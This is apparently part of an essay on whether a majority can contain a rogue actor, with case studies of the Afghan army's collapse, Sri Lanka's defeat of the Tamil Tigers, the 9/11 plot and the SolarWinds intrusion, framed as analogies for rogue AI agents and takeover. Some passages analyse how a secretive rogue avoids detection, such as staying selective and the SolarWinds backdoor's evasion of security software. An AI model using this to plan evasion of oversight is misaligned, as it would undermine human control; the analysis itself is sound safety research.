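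A small change can also stop the cascade. If the commander with a threshold of 3 had a threshold of 4 instead, that commander would wait for four others to give up first, but only three would. The other seven posts would hold, and the average threshold would again be 4.6.

News that reaches every commander does more damage. If all ten thresholds in the original list drop by one, two commanders give up immediately. If everyone then reacts at the same time to the latest count, the total rises to four, six, eight and then ten. The collapse takes five rounds, compared with ten when only one commander lost heart. The announcement that American troops and contractors would leave was news of this kind.

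This may be why the forecasts were so wrong. Some US intelligence estimates were that the government would last at least six months, and Schroden expected its forces to hold out around the cities until 2022. He had compared the two sides on five factors, four of them material, and now thinks, in hindsight, that he should have added morale and propaganda. But in the ten-commander example, even a perfect measure of average morale would not have predicted the outcome, because the outcome depends on whether there is a gap in the sequence of thresholds.

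The model leaves out the material effects of each surrender, which gave the Taliban weapons, freed their fighters to move on and closed another supply road. Some later commanders may have given up because their position was hopeless, whatever their colleagues did. The fighting in Herat and Lashkar Gah also shows that many units would surrender only after many others had, or not at all. But the model helps to explain the speed of the collapse, and it could also describe AI agents that join a rogue group once enough others have.

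### Resources or will

SIGAR's 2022 interim report, as VOA quoted it, called the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the collapse. The Doha agreement, negotiated without the Afghan government, committed the United States to leave. The Afghan government then released 5,000 Taliban prisoners under American pressure, and one of them later led the assault on Lashkar Gah. If the agreement was decisive, the outcome depended mainly on Washington's will to fight. Afghan troops had been dying in far greater numbers, about 66,000 over the war against 2,450 American service members, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’*. But the government was losing ground long before the withdrawal, which weakens this explanation. It controlled 217 districts in November 2017 and 129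 in April 2021, though some of that loss came after Doha.

Some people blame the Republic's defeat on the loss of American air support, which would mean that resources decided the war. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement. Sami Sadat, an Afghan general, told SIGAR that under the new rules American aircraft would hit only fighters who were shooting from within 150 meters of a checkpoint. The Taliban waited for the planes to leave to refuel. American forces had helped retake Kunduz in 2015, after the Taliban held it for 15 days, and had intervened again at Ghazni in 2018. This is fairly good evidence that air power could keep the cities from falling, though it could not end the war. The bombing and night raids also killed and maimed many civilians in Taliban-controlled areas.

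The third explanation is that the government was too corrupt and unpopular for anyone to defend it. "Nobody wanted to die for Ghani", a former interior minister told SIGAR. This explanation is also about will, this time on the Afghan side. But the army had kept fighting for years under a corrupt government, so this can't explain why the collapse came in 2021.

The evidence for all three is incomplete. The Pentagon and the State Department refused most of SIGAR's requests, and the Afghan officials it interviewed had reasons to blame someone else. The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up, may give a fuller account in its final report, due in August 2027.

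But the explanations are compatible. Corruption and unpaid wages probably left many commanders with low thresholds for giving up. American aircraft kept the first few from doing so, or won back what they had lost, and the withdrawal then lowered everyone's threshold at once. On this account, resources and will are hard to separate, because Afghan commanders' decisions depended on whether they expected Washington to keep using its resources. The United States was as rich in August 2021 as it had been two years earlier. The containment claim therefore requires a majority that holds most of the resources and whose members expect one another to keep using them for as long as the rogue can hold out.

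## Sri Lanka's defeat of the Tamil Tigers

Sri Lanka's government kept using its resources against the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, known as the Tamil Tigers, until its army destroyed the group and killed almost all its leaders in May 2009, after 26 years of civil war. The Tigers had fought for an independent state for the Tamils, a largely Hindu minority in the north and east of an island where most people are Sinhalese Buddhists. After independence from Britain in 1948, Sinhalese-led governments made Sinhala the only official language and limited the number of Tamils at universities. Armed Tamil groups formed in the 1970s. In July 1983 the Tigers killed 13 soldiers in an ambush, rioters killed at least 2,500 Tamils, and the war began.

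*The Taming of the Tigers* (Beehner, Collins and colleagues, 2017), a study for West Point, reconstructs the war from two weeks of interviews and battlefield tours. The interviewees included Tamils as well as soldiers, but many of the study's explanations for the victory come from Sri Lankan officers.

### What the Tigers had

At their peak in the mid-2000s, the Tigers held about 10,000 square kilometers, roughly a seventh of the island, and ran their own police and courts. START's *Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE) Narrative* puts their strength at 8,000 to 11,000 fighters in the war's last years. Stanford University's *Liberation Tigers of Tamil Elam* estimates their income at $200 million to $300 million a year, most of it from Tamils abroad. Human Rights Watch (2006) found that the Tigers often demanded a dollar, pound or euro for every day a person had lived in the West, or about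 3,650 for ten years. The Tigers sometimes kept people's passports until they paid.

The Tigers' naval wing, the Sea Tigers, had more than 4,000 members. Carter and Fernando's *The Rise of the Small Boats* reports that they destroyed about a third of the government's patrol boats, fast attack craft and gunboats. They attacked in swarms of small, fast boats, some packed with explosives and almost impossible to tell from the rest. Between raids, tractors hauled the boats two or three kilometers inland to hide them from aircraft. The air wing had only a few light planes, which caused more fear than damage.

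The Tigers also had a suicide unit, the Black Tigers, and carried out 168 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2000. They killed former Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi in 1991 and Sri Lanka's president, Ranasinghe Premadasa, in 1993. In 1996, a truck bomb at the Central Bank in Colombo killed 91 people and injured 1,400.

The Tigers could win open battles too. In July 1996 they overran the army base at Mullaitivu, killing as many as 1,200 soldiers. In 2000 they took Elephant Pass, the only land route to the northern city of Jaffna. The base there looked impregnable, but its water was undrinkable, so the garrison depended on daily deliveries of water. The Tigers seized the nearby supply bases and waited until the soldiers had to leave.

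### Twenty-two years without a decision

For most of the war, the government tried to force the Tigers to negotiate, as foreign experts advised. The Diplomat's *How Sri Lanka Won the War* (2015) counts five rounds of talks, all of which collapsed and apparently left the Tigers stronger. As late as 2006, a retired Indian general, A. S. Kalkat, said the Sri Lankan army could not win.

The Tigers' opponents had also helped to arm them. In the 1980s India gave Tamil militants weapons and training to put pressure on Sri Lanka's government. It changed its mind when it began to fear separatism among its own Tamils, and in 1987 it sent peacekeepers to disarm the Tigers, but the Tigers fought them. Sri Lanka's President Premadasa wanted the Indians gone, so his government secretly supplied the Tigers with weapons. The Indians left in 1990, and three years later a Tiger suicide bomber killed him. India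 and Sri Lanka were both far stronger than the Tigers and had reason to fear them, but each found them useful against the other.

Norway brokered a ceasefire in 2002. According to Vice Admiral Wasantha Karannagoda, the navy's commander, Sri Lanka cut its military budgets and bought almost no equipment over the next four years, while the Tigers continued to bring in weapons. He was explaining why he needed more money, but nobody seriously disputes that the Tigers used the ceasefire to rearm.

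### What changed after 2005

In November 2005 Mahinda Rajapaksa won the presidency on a promise to end the war, and his brother Gotabaya ran the defense ministry. Military recruitment rose from about 3,000 a year to 3,000 a month, and the army had more than 200,000 soldiers by 2009. The defense budget rose 46% in 2007 and another 20% in 2008. For 2009 it was about $1.5 billion, five to eight times the Tigers' annual income. In the northern campaign the army had 160,000 soldiers against 10,000 Tigers. The government's advantages in money and soldiers were both much smaller than the 99 to 1 in Christiano's argument.

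The army also learned to search for the Tigers in smaller groups, sending teams of four or eight men into the jungle for up to twenty days, supplied from hidden stores of food and ammunition. Officers in the field could make more decisions without asking headquarters. A joint command center coordinated the army's operations with the navy and air force. The navy lent 15,000 sailors to hold captured ground, so the best infantry could keep advancing. The coalition in Afghanistan never managed as much in twenty years, though none of these changes is remarkable by itself.

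#### The split

Velupillai Prabhakaran, the Tigers' founder, had made defection very hard. He built a system of informers, told his fighters to swallow cyanide if the army caught them, and killed anyone who looked like a rival. These precautions worked less well against a senior commander with his own followers. In 2004 the Tigers' eastern commander, Vinayagamoorthy Muralitharan, known as Karuna, broke with the northern leadership. He received an amnesty and the promise of a government post. His men became a pro-government militia and told the army where to find camps and senior commanders in the north. By 2007 the government controlled the east.

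It is unclear how many fighters the Tigers lost in the split. Beehner and colleagues say that Karuna led 6,000 men, but also that only about a quarter of the Tigers came from the east. START's yearly estimates of the Tigers' strength don't fall after the split.

The intelligence from Karuna's defection may have mattered more than the loss of fighters. In Deitchman's model of guerrilla war, the government needs 13% fewer soldiers to break even if a quarter of the insurgents leave. It needs 29% fewer if defectors reveal where the others are, doubling a soldier's chance of hitting each one. The army's officers valued informers above drones for the same reason, although one thought the army would have won without Karuna.

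#### The boats and the supply ships

At sea, the navy adopted the Tigers' swarm tactics. It had relied on fast attack craft of about 50 tons, which struggled against swarms of about 15 attack boats and eight to ten suicide boats. From 2006 it built hundreds of small fiberglass boats, each in 45 days, and sent them out in squadrons of 25 to 30. Carter and Fernando, one of whom fought the Sea Tigers as a naval officer, report that Lanchester's square law inspired the plan. In some battles the navy had as many as 60 boats. Against a swarm of 25, that is a ratio of 2.4 to 1, so under the square law each Tiger boat would have had to be almost six times as effective as a navy boat to break even.

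This is a real example of the strategy-stealing that Christiano had in mind. The navy copied the Sea Tigers' swarm tactics, except for the suicide boats, but only after more than a decade of losses. Fish (2009), in *Sri Lanka learns to counter Sea Tigers' swarm tactics*, reports that sea battles fell from 21 in 2006 to 11 in 2007 and four in 2008. The Tigers were also losing their coast and their supplies during those years, so the navy's small boats don't explain the whole decline.

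The supplies came from eight ocean-going ships that served as floating warehouses. They carried no name or flag and usually waited 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers from Sri Lanka. For each delivery, a ship moved to within 300 to 400 kilometers of the coast and passed its cargo to fishing trawlers, which the Sea Tigers escorted to shore. The navy sank 11 trawlers in 2006, but the trawlers were hard to find among hundreds of ordinary fishing boats, so the navy used informers and other intelligence to look for the ships instead.

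Sri Lanka's navy sank the first of eight Tamil Tiger ships on September 17, 2006, and three more in early 2007. The last four were near Australia's Cocos Islands, 3,000 kilometers from Sri Lanka. The navy had no frigates, so it sent patrol vessels armed with army artillery, with old tankers and trawlers in support. They sank three of the ships on September 10 and 11, 2007, and the fourth on October 7.

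Karannagoda said the loss of these supplies "turned the war". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Maritime Security* quotes the defense secretary as agreeing that the Tigers were badly short of weapons in the last battles. As an admiral, Karannagoda had reason to credit the navy, and 60% to 70% of the Tigers' weapons came from the Sri Lankan army, according to Stanford University's profile. But the Tigers could capture weapons only while they were winning, which they mostly weren't after 2006.

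The loss of the whole fleet within 13 months probably made the difference, because it left the Tigers no time to replace it. Sinking a few ships had not been enough. A naval presentation in ASEAN Regional Forum's *Maritime security* (2009) lists one ship that the navy destroyed in 1996 and two more in 2003, during the ceasefire, yet the Tigers returned to war in 2006 with better boats than before.

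#### The foreign bans

India banned the Tigers in 1992, the United States designated them a terrorist organization in 1997, and Britain and Australia followed in 2001. Canada and the European Union waited until April and May 2006, when the war was already restarting. The bans made the Tigers' fundraising riskier and isolated them diplomatically. But Arab News' *LTTE Raises $300m Through Fake Charities* cites a finding by Jane's, the defense publisher, that they raised $200 million to $300 million a year despite the crackdown. On this evidence, the government's interception of weapons at sea did more to weaken the Tigers than its allies' efforts to cut off their funding.

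### The last campaign

The Tigers might have survived if they had gone back into hiding. One Sri Lankan commander said that if they had stayed guerrillas, "they'd still be fighting". After losing Jaffna in 1995, they had withdrawn to the jungle, reorganized, and taken Mullaitivu the next year. This time they defended their territory in uniform, with artillery, against a much larger army. At 16 to 1, the square law implies that each Tiger had to be 256 times as effective as a soldier to match the army.

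Nobody knows for certain why they didn't, since their leaders are dead. They wanted foreign governments to recognize their state, and a state has to hold land. They had also beaten the army before and may have been overconfident. A Tamil interviewee in Jaffna said that from 2007 Prabhakaran saw no hope except another ceasefire imposed from abroad. That would explain why the Tigers kept civilians around them as they retreated, since enough civilian deaths might have forced other countries to step in.

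The government formally ended the ceasefire in January 2008. It took Kilinochchi, the Tigers' capital, on January 2, 2009, and Mullaitivu on January 25. By mid-February about 50,000 soldiers were closing in on one or two thousand fighters, while the navy blocked any escape by sea. The United States, the European Union and others called for a short ceasefire, but the government refused until April, when it paused the fighting for two days at most. The Tigers admitted defeat on May 17, and their leader, Prabhakaran, died within a day or two.

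### The civilians

Around 250,000 civilians were on the Tigers' last strip of coast, an area of about thirty square kilometers. The Tigers shot people who tried to leave, and government soldiers reportedly fired on some of them too. The government declared part of the area a no-fire zone and then shelled it. According to Beehner and colleagues, its forces hit more than 30 hospitals between December 2008 and May 2009. The first shell landed at one of them, in Putumattalan, less than ten hours after both sides received its coordinates.

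In 2011 a panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general found credible allegations of serious crimes by both sides. It estimated that up to 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months. The government called the report biased and said it had followed a policy of zero civilian casualties, as the legal commentary *UN Panel of Experts Report on the Sri Lanka Conflict* noted at the time. Human Rights Watch (2012) criticized Sri Lanka's own commission of inquiry for attributing civilian deaths to "crossfire" and largely ignoring the panel's findings. The government estimated that 9,000 people died in the final phase, a figure Pinney compares with the UN's in *Can the Sri Lanka Army be Described as a Counterinsurgency Force?* The true number is hard to establish because the government kept journalists and international monitors out.

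### Did victory depend on breaking the law?

Lionel Beehner argued in 2010 that "brute military force" had ended the war (quoted in Farley 2010, *How Did the Sri Lankan Government Beat the LTTE?*). The later West Point study, on which he was lead author, concludes that countries that follow international norms have difficulty defeating insurgents. Sri Lanka encouraged this view by describing its callousness toward civilian casualties as a key to its success, as Smith (2010) notes in *Understanding Sri Lanka's Defeat of the Tamil Tigers*. That claim is hard to reconcile with a policy of causing no civilian casualties.

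Beehner and colleagues think overwhelming force works only when outsiders have little influence, the public supports the war, and the state is fighting on its own territory and can cut off the insurgents' supplies. Ford, who studied the war at the US Air War College, similarly argues that brute force succeeded because the government had established or exploited favorable conditions and the Tigers had become a conventional army.

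The order of events supports these qualifications. The Tigers had lost the east and all eight supply ships by the end of 2007, and their capital by 2 January 2009. Most of the killing that the UN panel investigated came after that, so it can't explain why the Tigers were losing. Both sides had also attacked civilians throughout the 1980s and 1990s, and the government had not won then.

The best argument that Sri Lanka had to break the laws of war to win is that the Tigers had repeatedly recovered during ceasefires, and might have done so again if the government had given in to foreign pressure in February 2009. This was a good reason to keep fighting, but the army could lawfully have done that without shelling hospitals. A lawful siege would probably have taken longer, with the Tigers still holding the civilians and hoping for rescue, and some leaders might have escaped. Lawlessness may therefore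 have made the victory faster and more complete, but it is unlikely to have decided who won.

Sri Lanka shows that a majority can destroy a capable rogue actor if it can find the enemy, cut off its supplies and stay united. The government needed more than two decades to do all three at once, and the UN estimates that the war killed 80,000 to 100,000 people. The government could learn slowly and still win because nothing the Tigers did in the meantime could destroy the state.

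## The September 11 attacks and what terrorism achieves

Sri Lanka had 26 years to learn how to beat the Tamil Tigers, but the attacks of September 11, 2001, lasted less than two hours. Nineteen men from al-Qaeda, the Islamist network that Osama bin Laden ran from Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The fullest account is by the 9/11 Commission (2004), which Congress and the president created to investigate the attacks.

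### What each side had

According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. About $300,000 of that passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts, and the hijackers spent it mainly on flying lessons, travel and living expenses. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the staff's estimate that al-Qaeda had about $30 million a year, so the plot used less than 1% of what the network could have spent over the nearly two years of preparation.

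American intelligence agencies had a combined budget of $26.7 billion in 1998, the last year before the attacks for which the government published a figure. That was about 900 times al-Qaeda's budget. Nobody could say how much went to counterterrorism, because the agencies budgeted for things like satellites and field agents and didn't track what each was for. The FBI's counterterrorism spending had barely changed since 1998, and in 2000 it had twice as many agents working on drugs as on counterterrorism. Dale Watson, its head of counterterrorism, later told the Commission that he had two analysts studying the threat from bin Laden and would have liked 500. The air force kept 14 fighters on alert for the whole country.

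The U.S. effort to contain Serbia in the late 1990s was orders of magnitude larger than the effort against al-Qaeda, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*. This allocation was reasonable if al-Qaeda was a nuisance, and the record until then suggested that it might be. The same chapter notes that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11.

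### Three warnings

The government had identified one of the hijackers 20 months before the attacks. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur. It knew he had an American visa, but it didn't tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist. It lost him in Bangkok, and on January 15 he and another future hijacker, Nawaf al Hazmi, landed in Los Angeles. In March the CIA received a cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Several people opened it, but the officer who had handled the case had moved on to other work. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own files, but it waited to be asked.

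The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes a meeting between the CIA and the FBI on June 11, 2001. An FBI analyst showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to FBI agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American warship, in Yemen. The agents asked who the men were and why someone had been following them. The FBI analyst had intercepts that would have interested them, but the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, but said nothing because he thought he wasn't authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days later Mihdhar got a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

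Another FBI analyst, who was working at the CIA, pieced the story together in her free time and realized on August 21 what it meant. The next day, the immigration service confirmed that Mihdhar was probably in the country. On August 28, the FBI asked its New York office to find him, but marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. An experienced agent from the *Cole* investigation wanted to join the search. Headquarters refused because of "the wall", a set of 1995 rules on sharing intelligence with criminal prosecutors. Agents had come to believe that the rules banned far more than they did, and the rules didn't apply to this case. The search went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on September 11.

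The second warning never left the FBI. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona. He suggested that bin Laden might be sending students there and asked headquarters to list the country's flight schools and check their applicants' visas. He addressed the memo to the managers of two units at headquarters, including the one responsible for bin Laden, but they didn't see it until after the attacks. Two agents in New York also received it, but their office did not act on it.

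In August, Zacarias Moussaoui, a student at a Minnesota flight school who could barely fly, wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The FBI's Minneapolis office suspected a hijacking, and the immigration service arrested him for overstaying his visa. To search his laptop under foreign intelligence law, the FBI had to connect him to a foreign power. France linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters thought that wasn't enough. Britain didn't give the FBI's inquiry priority, and learned only on September 13 that he had been in an al-Qaeda training camp. Ahmed Ressam, a terrorist cooperating with American investigators, could have recognized him from the camps, but nobody had asked Ressam. Headquarters also stopped Minneapolis from sending its full report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was responsible for airline security, and instead sent a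 summary that left out the case agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane.

By late August, one section at FBI headquarters had the Phoenix memo, the Moussaoui case and the search for Mihdhar, and nobody there connected them. George Tenet, the CIA director, had heard about Moussaoui in a briefing called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he regarded the case as the FBI's. The FBI's acting director didn't hear about Moussaoui or the search until September 11.

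More money would have helped with some of these failures, but most of them were failures to share information that people already had. Anyone who passed on a secret risked breaking a rule, while the benefit went to another office. The attackers could coordinate more easily, though they also made mistakes. Mihdhar broke cover by leaving the country in 2000, and he and Hazmi lived in the United States under their real names. Moussaoui was in contact with one of the plot's organizers. The government learned of each mistake too late to make use of it.

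The plot was less obvious than it can seem in hindsight. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculation among tens of thousands of threats. The Commission doubts that watchlisting the two men would have been enough to stop the plot, since al-Qaeda replaced operatives who couldn't enter the country and neither man was one of the pilots. But it thinks detaining them in August might have derailed the plot.

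The agencies were able to share information. In December 1999, after Jordan arrested 16 terrorists and a customs agent caught Ressam with explosives at the Canadian border, information flowed freely for several weeks, even to local police and airport managers. The country was already nervous about the millennium, and Ressam's arrest was on the front pages. Once the alarm passed, the agencies returned to their old habits. This suggests that a majority can coordinate well when all its members can see the threat, but by then a rogue has already lost some of its surprise.

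### How long the surprise lasted

Security staff and a computer system had selected ten of the nineteen hijackers for extra attention at the airports that morning. The only result was special handling of their checked bags, because the system's designers were worried about bombs in luggage. The procedures for responding to a hijacking were also out of date. They assumed that a hijacked plane would be easy to find, that there would be time to consult senior officials, and that the hijackers would want to negotiate.

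The times below come from the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*.

| Flight | Hijackers attack | Controllers suspect a hijacking | Military hears of it | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | about 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, North Tower |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03, South Tower |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | about 9:20 | 9:34, only as missing | 9:37, Pentagon |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania |

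The detection lag for the first plane was only about 11 minutes, partly because a hijacker who meant to address the passengers pressed the wrong button and spoke to air traffic control. The response lag mattered more. Two fighters took off from Massachusetts at 8:53, after the first crash, and waited off Long Island because nobody knew where to send them. They reached Manhattan at 9:25. Thirty-five minutes after American 11 had hit the tower, the FAA reported that it was still flying toward Washington. Three fighters took off from Virginia to intercept it, flew out over the ocean by mistake, and were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

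Warnings to other pilots were slow too. At 9:07 controllers in Boston asked the FAA's national command center to tell all planes to secure their cockpits, but there is no evidence that it did. A United dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began warning his flights on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached United 93 at about 9:24. The captain asked him to confirm it two minutes later, and the hijackers attacked at 9:28.

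The hijackers claimed to have a bomb and forced the passengers to the back of the plane. At least ten passengers and two of the crew spoke by phone to people on the ground, and during at least five calls they exchanged news of the attacks in New York. The passengers voted on whether to fight, and at 9:57 they rushed the cockpit. The hijacker at the controls rolled the plane from side to side and pitched it up and down to throw them off their feet. At 10:03, with the passengers still attacking, the hijackers crashed it about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. The plane's target was the Capitol or the White House.

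The news changed what it made sense for a passenger to do. Suppose that a passenger who sits still has a 95% chance of surviving an ordinary hijacking and no chance of surviving a suicide attack, while fighting back offers a 10% chance in either case. If q is the probability that the attack is suicidal, then fighting is better only when

0.10 > 0.95 × (1 − q),

which means that q has to be above about 89%. Few passengers would have thought it that likely at 8:30. By 9:57 those on United 93 could be nearly certain.

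On this evidence, al-Qaeda's method stopped working about 70 minutes after the first crash, once its targets understood it. But United 93 also took off more than 25 minutes late. If it had left on schedule and the hijackers had struck as early in the flight as the other teams did, they would have taken over at about the time the first plane hit the tower, and the passengers would have had less time to find out what was happening. The hijackers were also a man short, because an immigration inspector in Florida had turned away the likely fifth member of the team in August. On United 175, a passenger told his mother that people on board were thinking of storming the cockpit, but he called at 8:59, four minutes before the plane crashed. So the passengers of United 93 needed time as well as information, and an attack that took effect all at once would not have given them time to respond.

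The authorities also recovered quickly in one respect. Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the FAA's command center, ordered every plane in the country to land after he learned at 9:42 that the Pentagon had been hit. Nobody had ever given such an order, but about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. The FAA handled United 93 less well. At 9:49 the command center suggested that someone should decide whether to send fighters, FAA headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room", and the agency never asked the military for help with the flight.

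### Whether the attackers won

The United States spent about $908 billion on fighting and rebuilding in Afghanistan alone, according to the SIGAR figures, or roughly $1.8 million for every dollar the plot cost. Bin Laden made a similar calculation in a 2004 video. He put America's losses at more than $500 billion and boasted of bleeding the country into bankruptcy.

These figures are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. Most of the money went on a war and building a state, and Washington could have chosen to spend much less. Stronger cockpit doors and a warning to crews about suicide hijackings would have been far cheaper and might have stopped this attack. But a defender would have had to think of these measures in advance and pay for similar precautions against many attacks that never came. The figures do show that a rogue can cause much of its damage through the majority's reaction.

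Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, lists four stated aims of al-Qaeda: to expel the United States from the Persian Gulf, to end its support for Israel, to end its support for Muslim governments that al-Qaeda considered apostate, and to spare Muslims from "Crusader wars". He counts the first as a limited success and the others as failures. Most of the American forces that left Saudi Arabia in 2003 moved to Qatar, which is also on the Gulf. As for the fourth aim, the United States responded to the attacks by invading Afghanistan, and it invaded Iraq in 2003.

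The best argument that al-Qaeda won anyway is bin Laden's video, which implies that he wanted an expensive war. Even if he did, al-Qaeda didn't prevail. It survived and did enormous damage, but it lost its Afghan sanctuary in the war, and American forces killed bin Laden in 2011. OODA Loop's *Al Qaeda Finances Down, Panel Says* (2004) reports that the network's budget fell from $30 million a year to perhaps a few million. Its capabilities didn't fall in proportion, because attacks are cheap and it no longer had to support the Taliban.

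### How often terrorism works

Abrahms asked the same question about all 28 groups that the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001, which had 42 policy aims between them. He graded each outcome as a total, partial or limited success or as a failure. He graded generously, counting partial successes as successes and crediting groups even when something else, such as a peace process, might explain the result.

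The terrorist groups Abrahms studied achieved three of their 42 aims, or 7%. Counting limited successes raises the figure to 17%. Economic sanctions, which few people consider a powerful tool, succeed about 34% of the time, according to the main study of them. Hezbollah achieved two of the three successes by driving foreign peacekeepers and later Israel out of southern Lebanon. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka, which they lost three years after Abrahms published his study.

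In Abrahms's list, groups that mostly attacked military or diplomatic targets achieved three of their 14 aims, while groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28. He argues that this is because people infer an attacker's motives from the effects of the attack. A government whose civilians are dying concludes that the group wants to destroy its society, whatever its stated aims, and sees no point in making concessions. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 42 aims, all three would have gone to the first set of groups only about 3% of the time. But Hezbollah accounts for two of the three, so the pattern depends on two organizations.

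Other scholars think terrorism works more often. Robert Pape studied suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 and found that six of eleven coincided with significant policy changes by the target state. Abrahms replies that ten of the eleven were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and that Pape counts small concessions as victories. One such concession was Israel's release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin from prison while it was imprisoning and killing many other militants. Pape's count is therefore better evidence that terrorists can win some concessions than that they achieve their goals.

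Abrahms's sample probably makes terrorism look less effective than it is. Every group in it was still active after 2001, and a group that has won usually stops. The sample therefore omits the Irgun, which bombed British targets in Palestine, and Algeria's National Liberation Front, which fought French rule. Abrahms also leaves out intermediate aims such as publicity, though he agrees terrorism often achieves them. After Palestinian terrorists killed eleven members of Israel's team at the 1972 Olympics, for example, the UN General Assembly invited Yasser Arafat to speak.

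RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End*, by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, avoids the first problem by including groups that had disappeared. It covers 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006, of which 268 had ended without splintering into other groups. Of those 268, 43% joined the political process, police and intelligence agencies broke up 40%, military force defeated 7%, and 10% won. Many of the groups that joined the political process gave up violence in return for part of what they wanted, but outright victory was rare. Counting the groups that splintered or were still fighting as not having won lowers the share of victories to about 4%.

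These studies count a group as successful when a government gives it what it wants, so the victims have some control over the result, though much less over whether an attack kills them. The hijackers destroyed the World Trade Center without a concession from anyone, and Abrahms would still record a failure. A success rate of 7% or 10% is therefore weak evidence for the containment claim, because a single catastrophe would refute that claim even if the rogue got nothing else it wanted.

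## The SolarWinds intrusion and the time it takes to notice an intruder

Spies who break into a computer network usually need to stay unnoticed for months, so the time it takes to detect them matters more than it did for the September 11 hijackers. By January 2019, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had entered the network of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software helps other organizations run their networks. In 2020 the spies used SolarWinds software updates to reach American government agencies and firms. A private security company discovered the operation that December, almost two years after it began.

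### How one company's updates opened other networks

Investigators moved the start date of the intrusion earlier as they learned more. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, put it at September 2019. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) put it at January 2019. SolarWinds found that the intruders had used stolen passwords to explore its email and development systems for at least nine months before trying anything else, but never established how they first got in.

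In October 2019 the intruders tested their method by slipping harmless code into Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. In February 2020 they began adding a backdoor, a program that gives an outsider remote access, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent it out in updates between March and June. The intruders tampered with the automated process that turns source code into a finished product and left the source code itself unchanged, so programmers who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

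Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security firm FireEye, described the backdoor at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The backdoor did nothing for the first 11 days, so that nobody would connect its activity with the update. It also shut down security programs and disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic. The customers who installed it were following standard security advice to update software promptly.

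Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the tainted update, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders used it to hack fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed it or ran Orion on servers without internet access, and the intruders ignored nearly all the rest. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, who led the government's response, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims. Her count probably includes organizations that the same intruders hacked in other ways, such as with passwords stolen from other websites. Senators cited a press report that as many as 30% of the victims were hacked in these other ways. That would leave at least 76 of the 109 hacked through the update, which fits the company's estimate.

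The intruders had good reason to be so selective, because any victim might discover them. Suppose that each hacked organization has a 1 in 4,000 chance of discovering them in any week, independently of the others. With 100 victims, the first discovery would take about 40 weeks on average, which is close to what happened. With 18,000 victims, it would take less than two days. A rogue that depends on secrecy therefore can't easily use all its access unless it can finish within those two days.

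### Who noticed, and what they made of it

The Justice Department saw the first sign of the intrusion in late May 2020, according to a Wired account quoted in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023). A department server with a trial copy of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department called in Microsoft and Mandiant, a security firm that FireEye owned. The investigators suspected a flaw in Orion and contacted SolarWinds, but its engineers couldn't find one in their code. The discussions stopped in July, and a month later the department bought Orion.

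On October 5, the security company Palo Alto Networks blocked an attempt to run a malicious program on its own Orion server. It disconnected the server, concluded that it had lost no data, and told SolarWinds. Its research team, Unit 42, later wrote, "We thought this was an isolated incident."

FireEye got its first clue in late November (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). An alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often register a second phone when a popular new model comes out, but FireEye checked, and this employee hadn't. Over the following weeks, more than 100 of its staff worked on the case almost around the clock. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the Orion software, whose update contained 18,000 files, and found the backdoor.

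FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on December 12 and published a description the next day so that others could search for it. The government's cybersecurity agency issued an emergency order to federal agencies the same day. By December 15, Microsoft and other companies had taken over the internet address that the backdoor contacted and used it to send a command that shut the backdoor down.

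The response came about three weeks after the odd alert and only a few days after the discovery of the backdoor. But the command did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network. In February 2021 the government was still trying to expel them and expected the investigation to take several more months.

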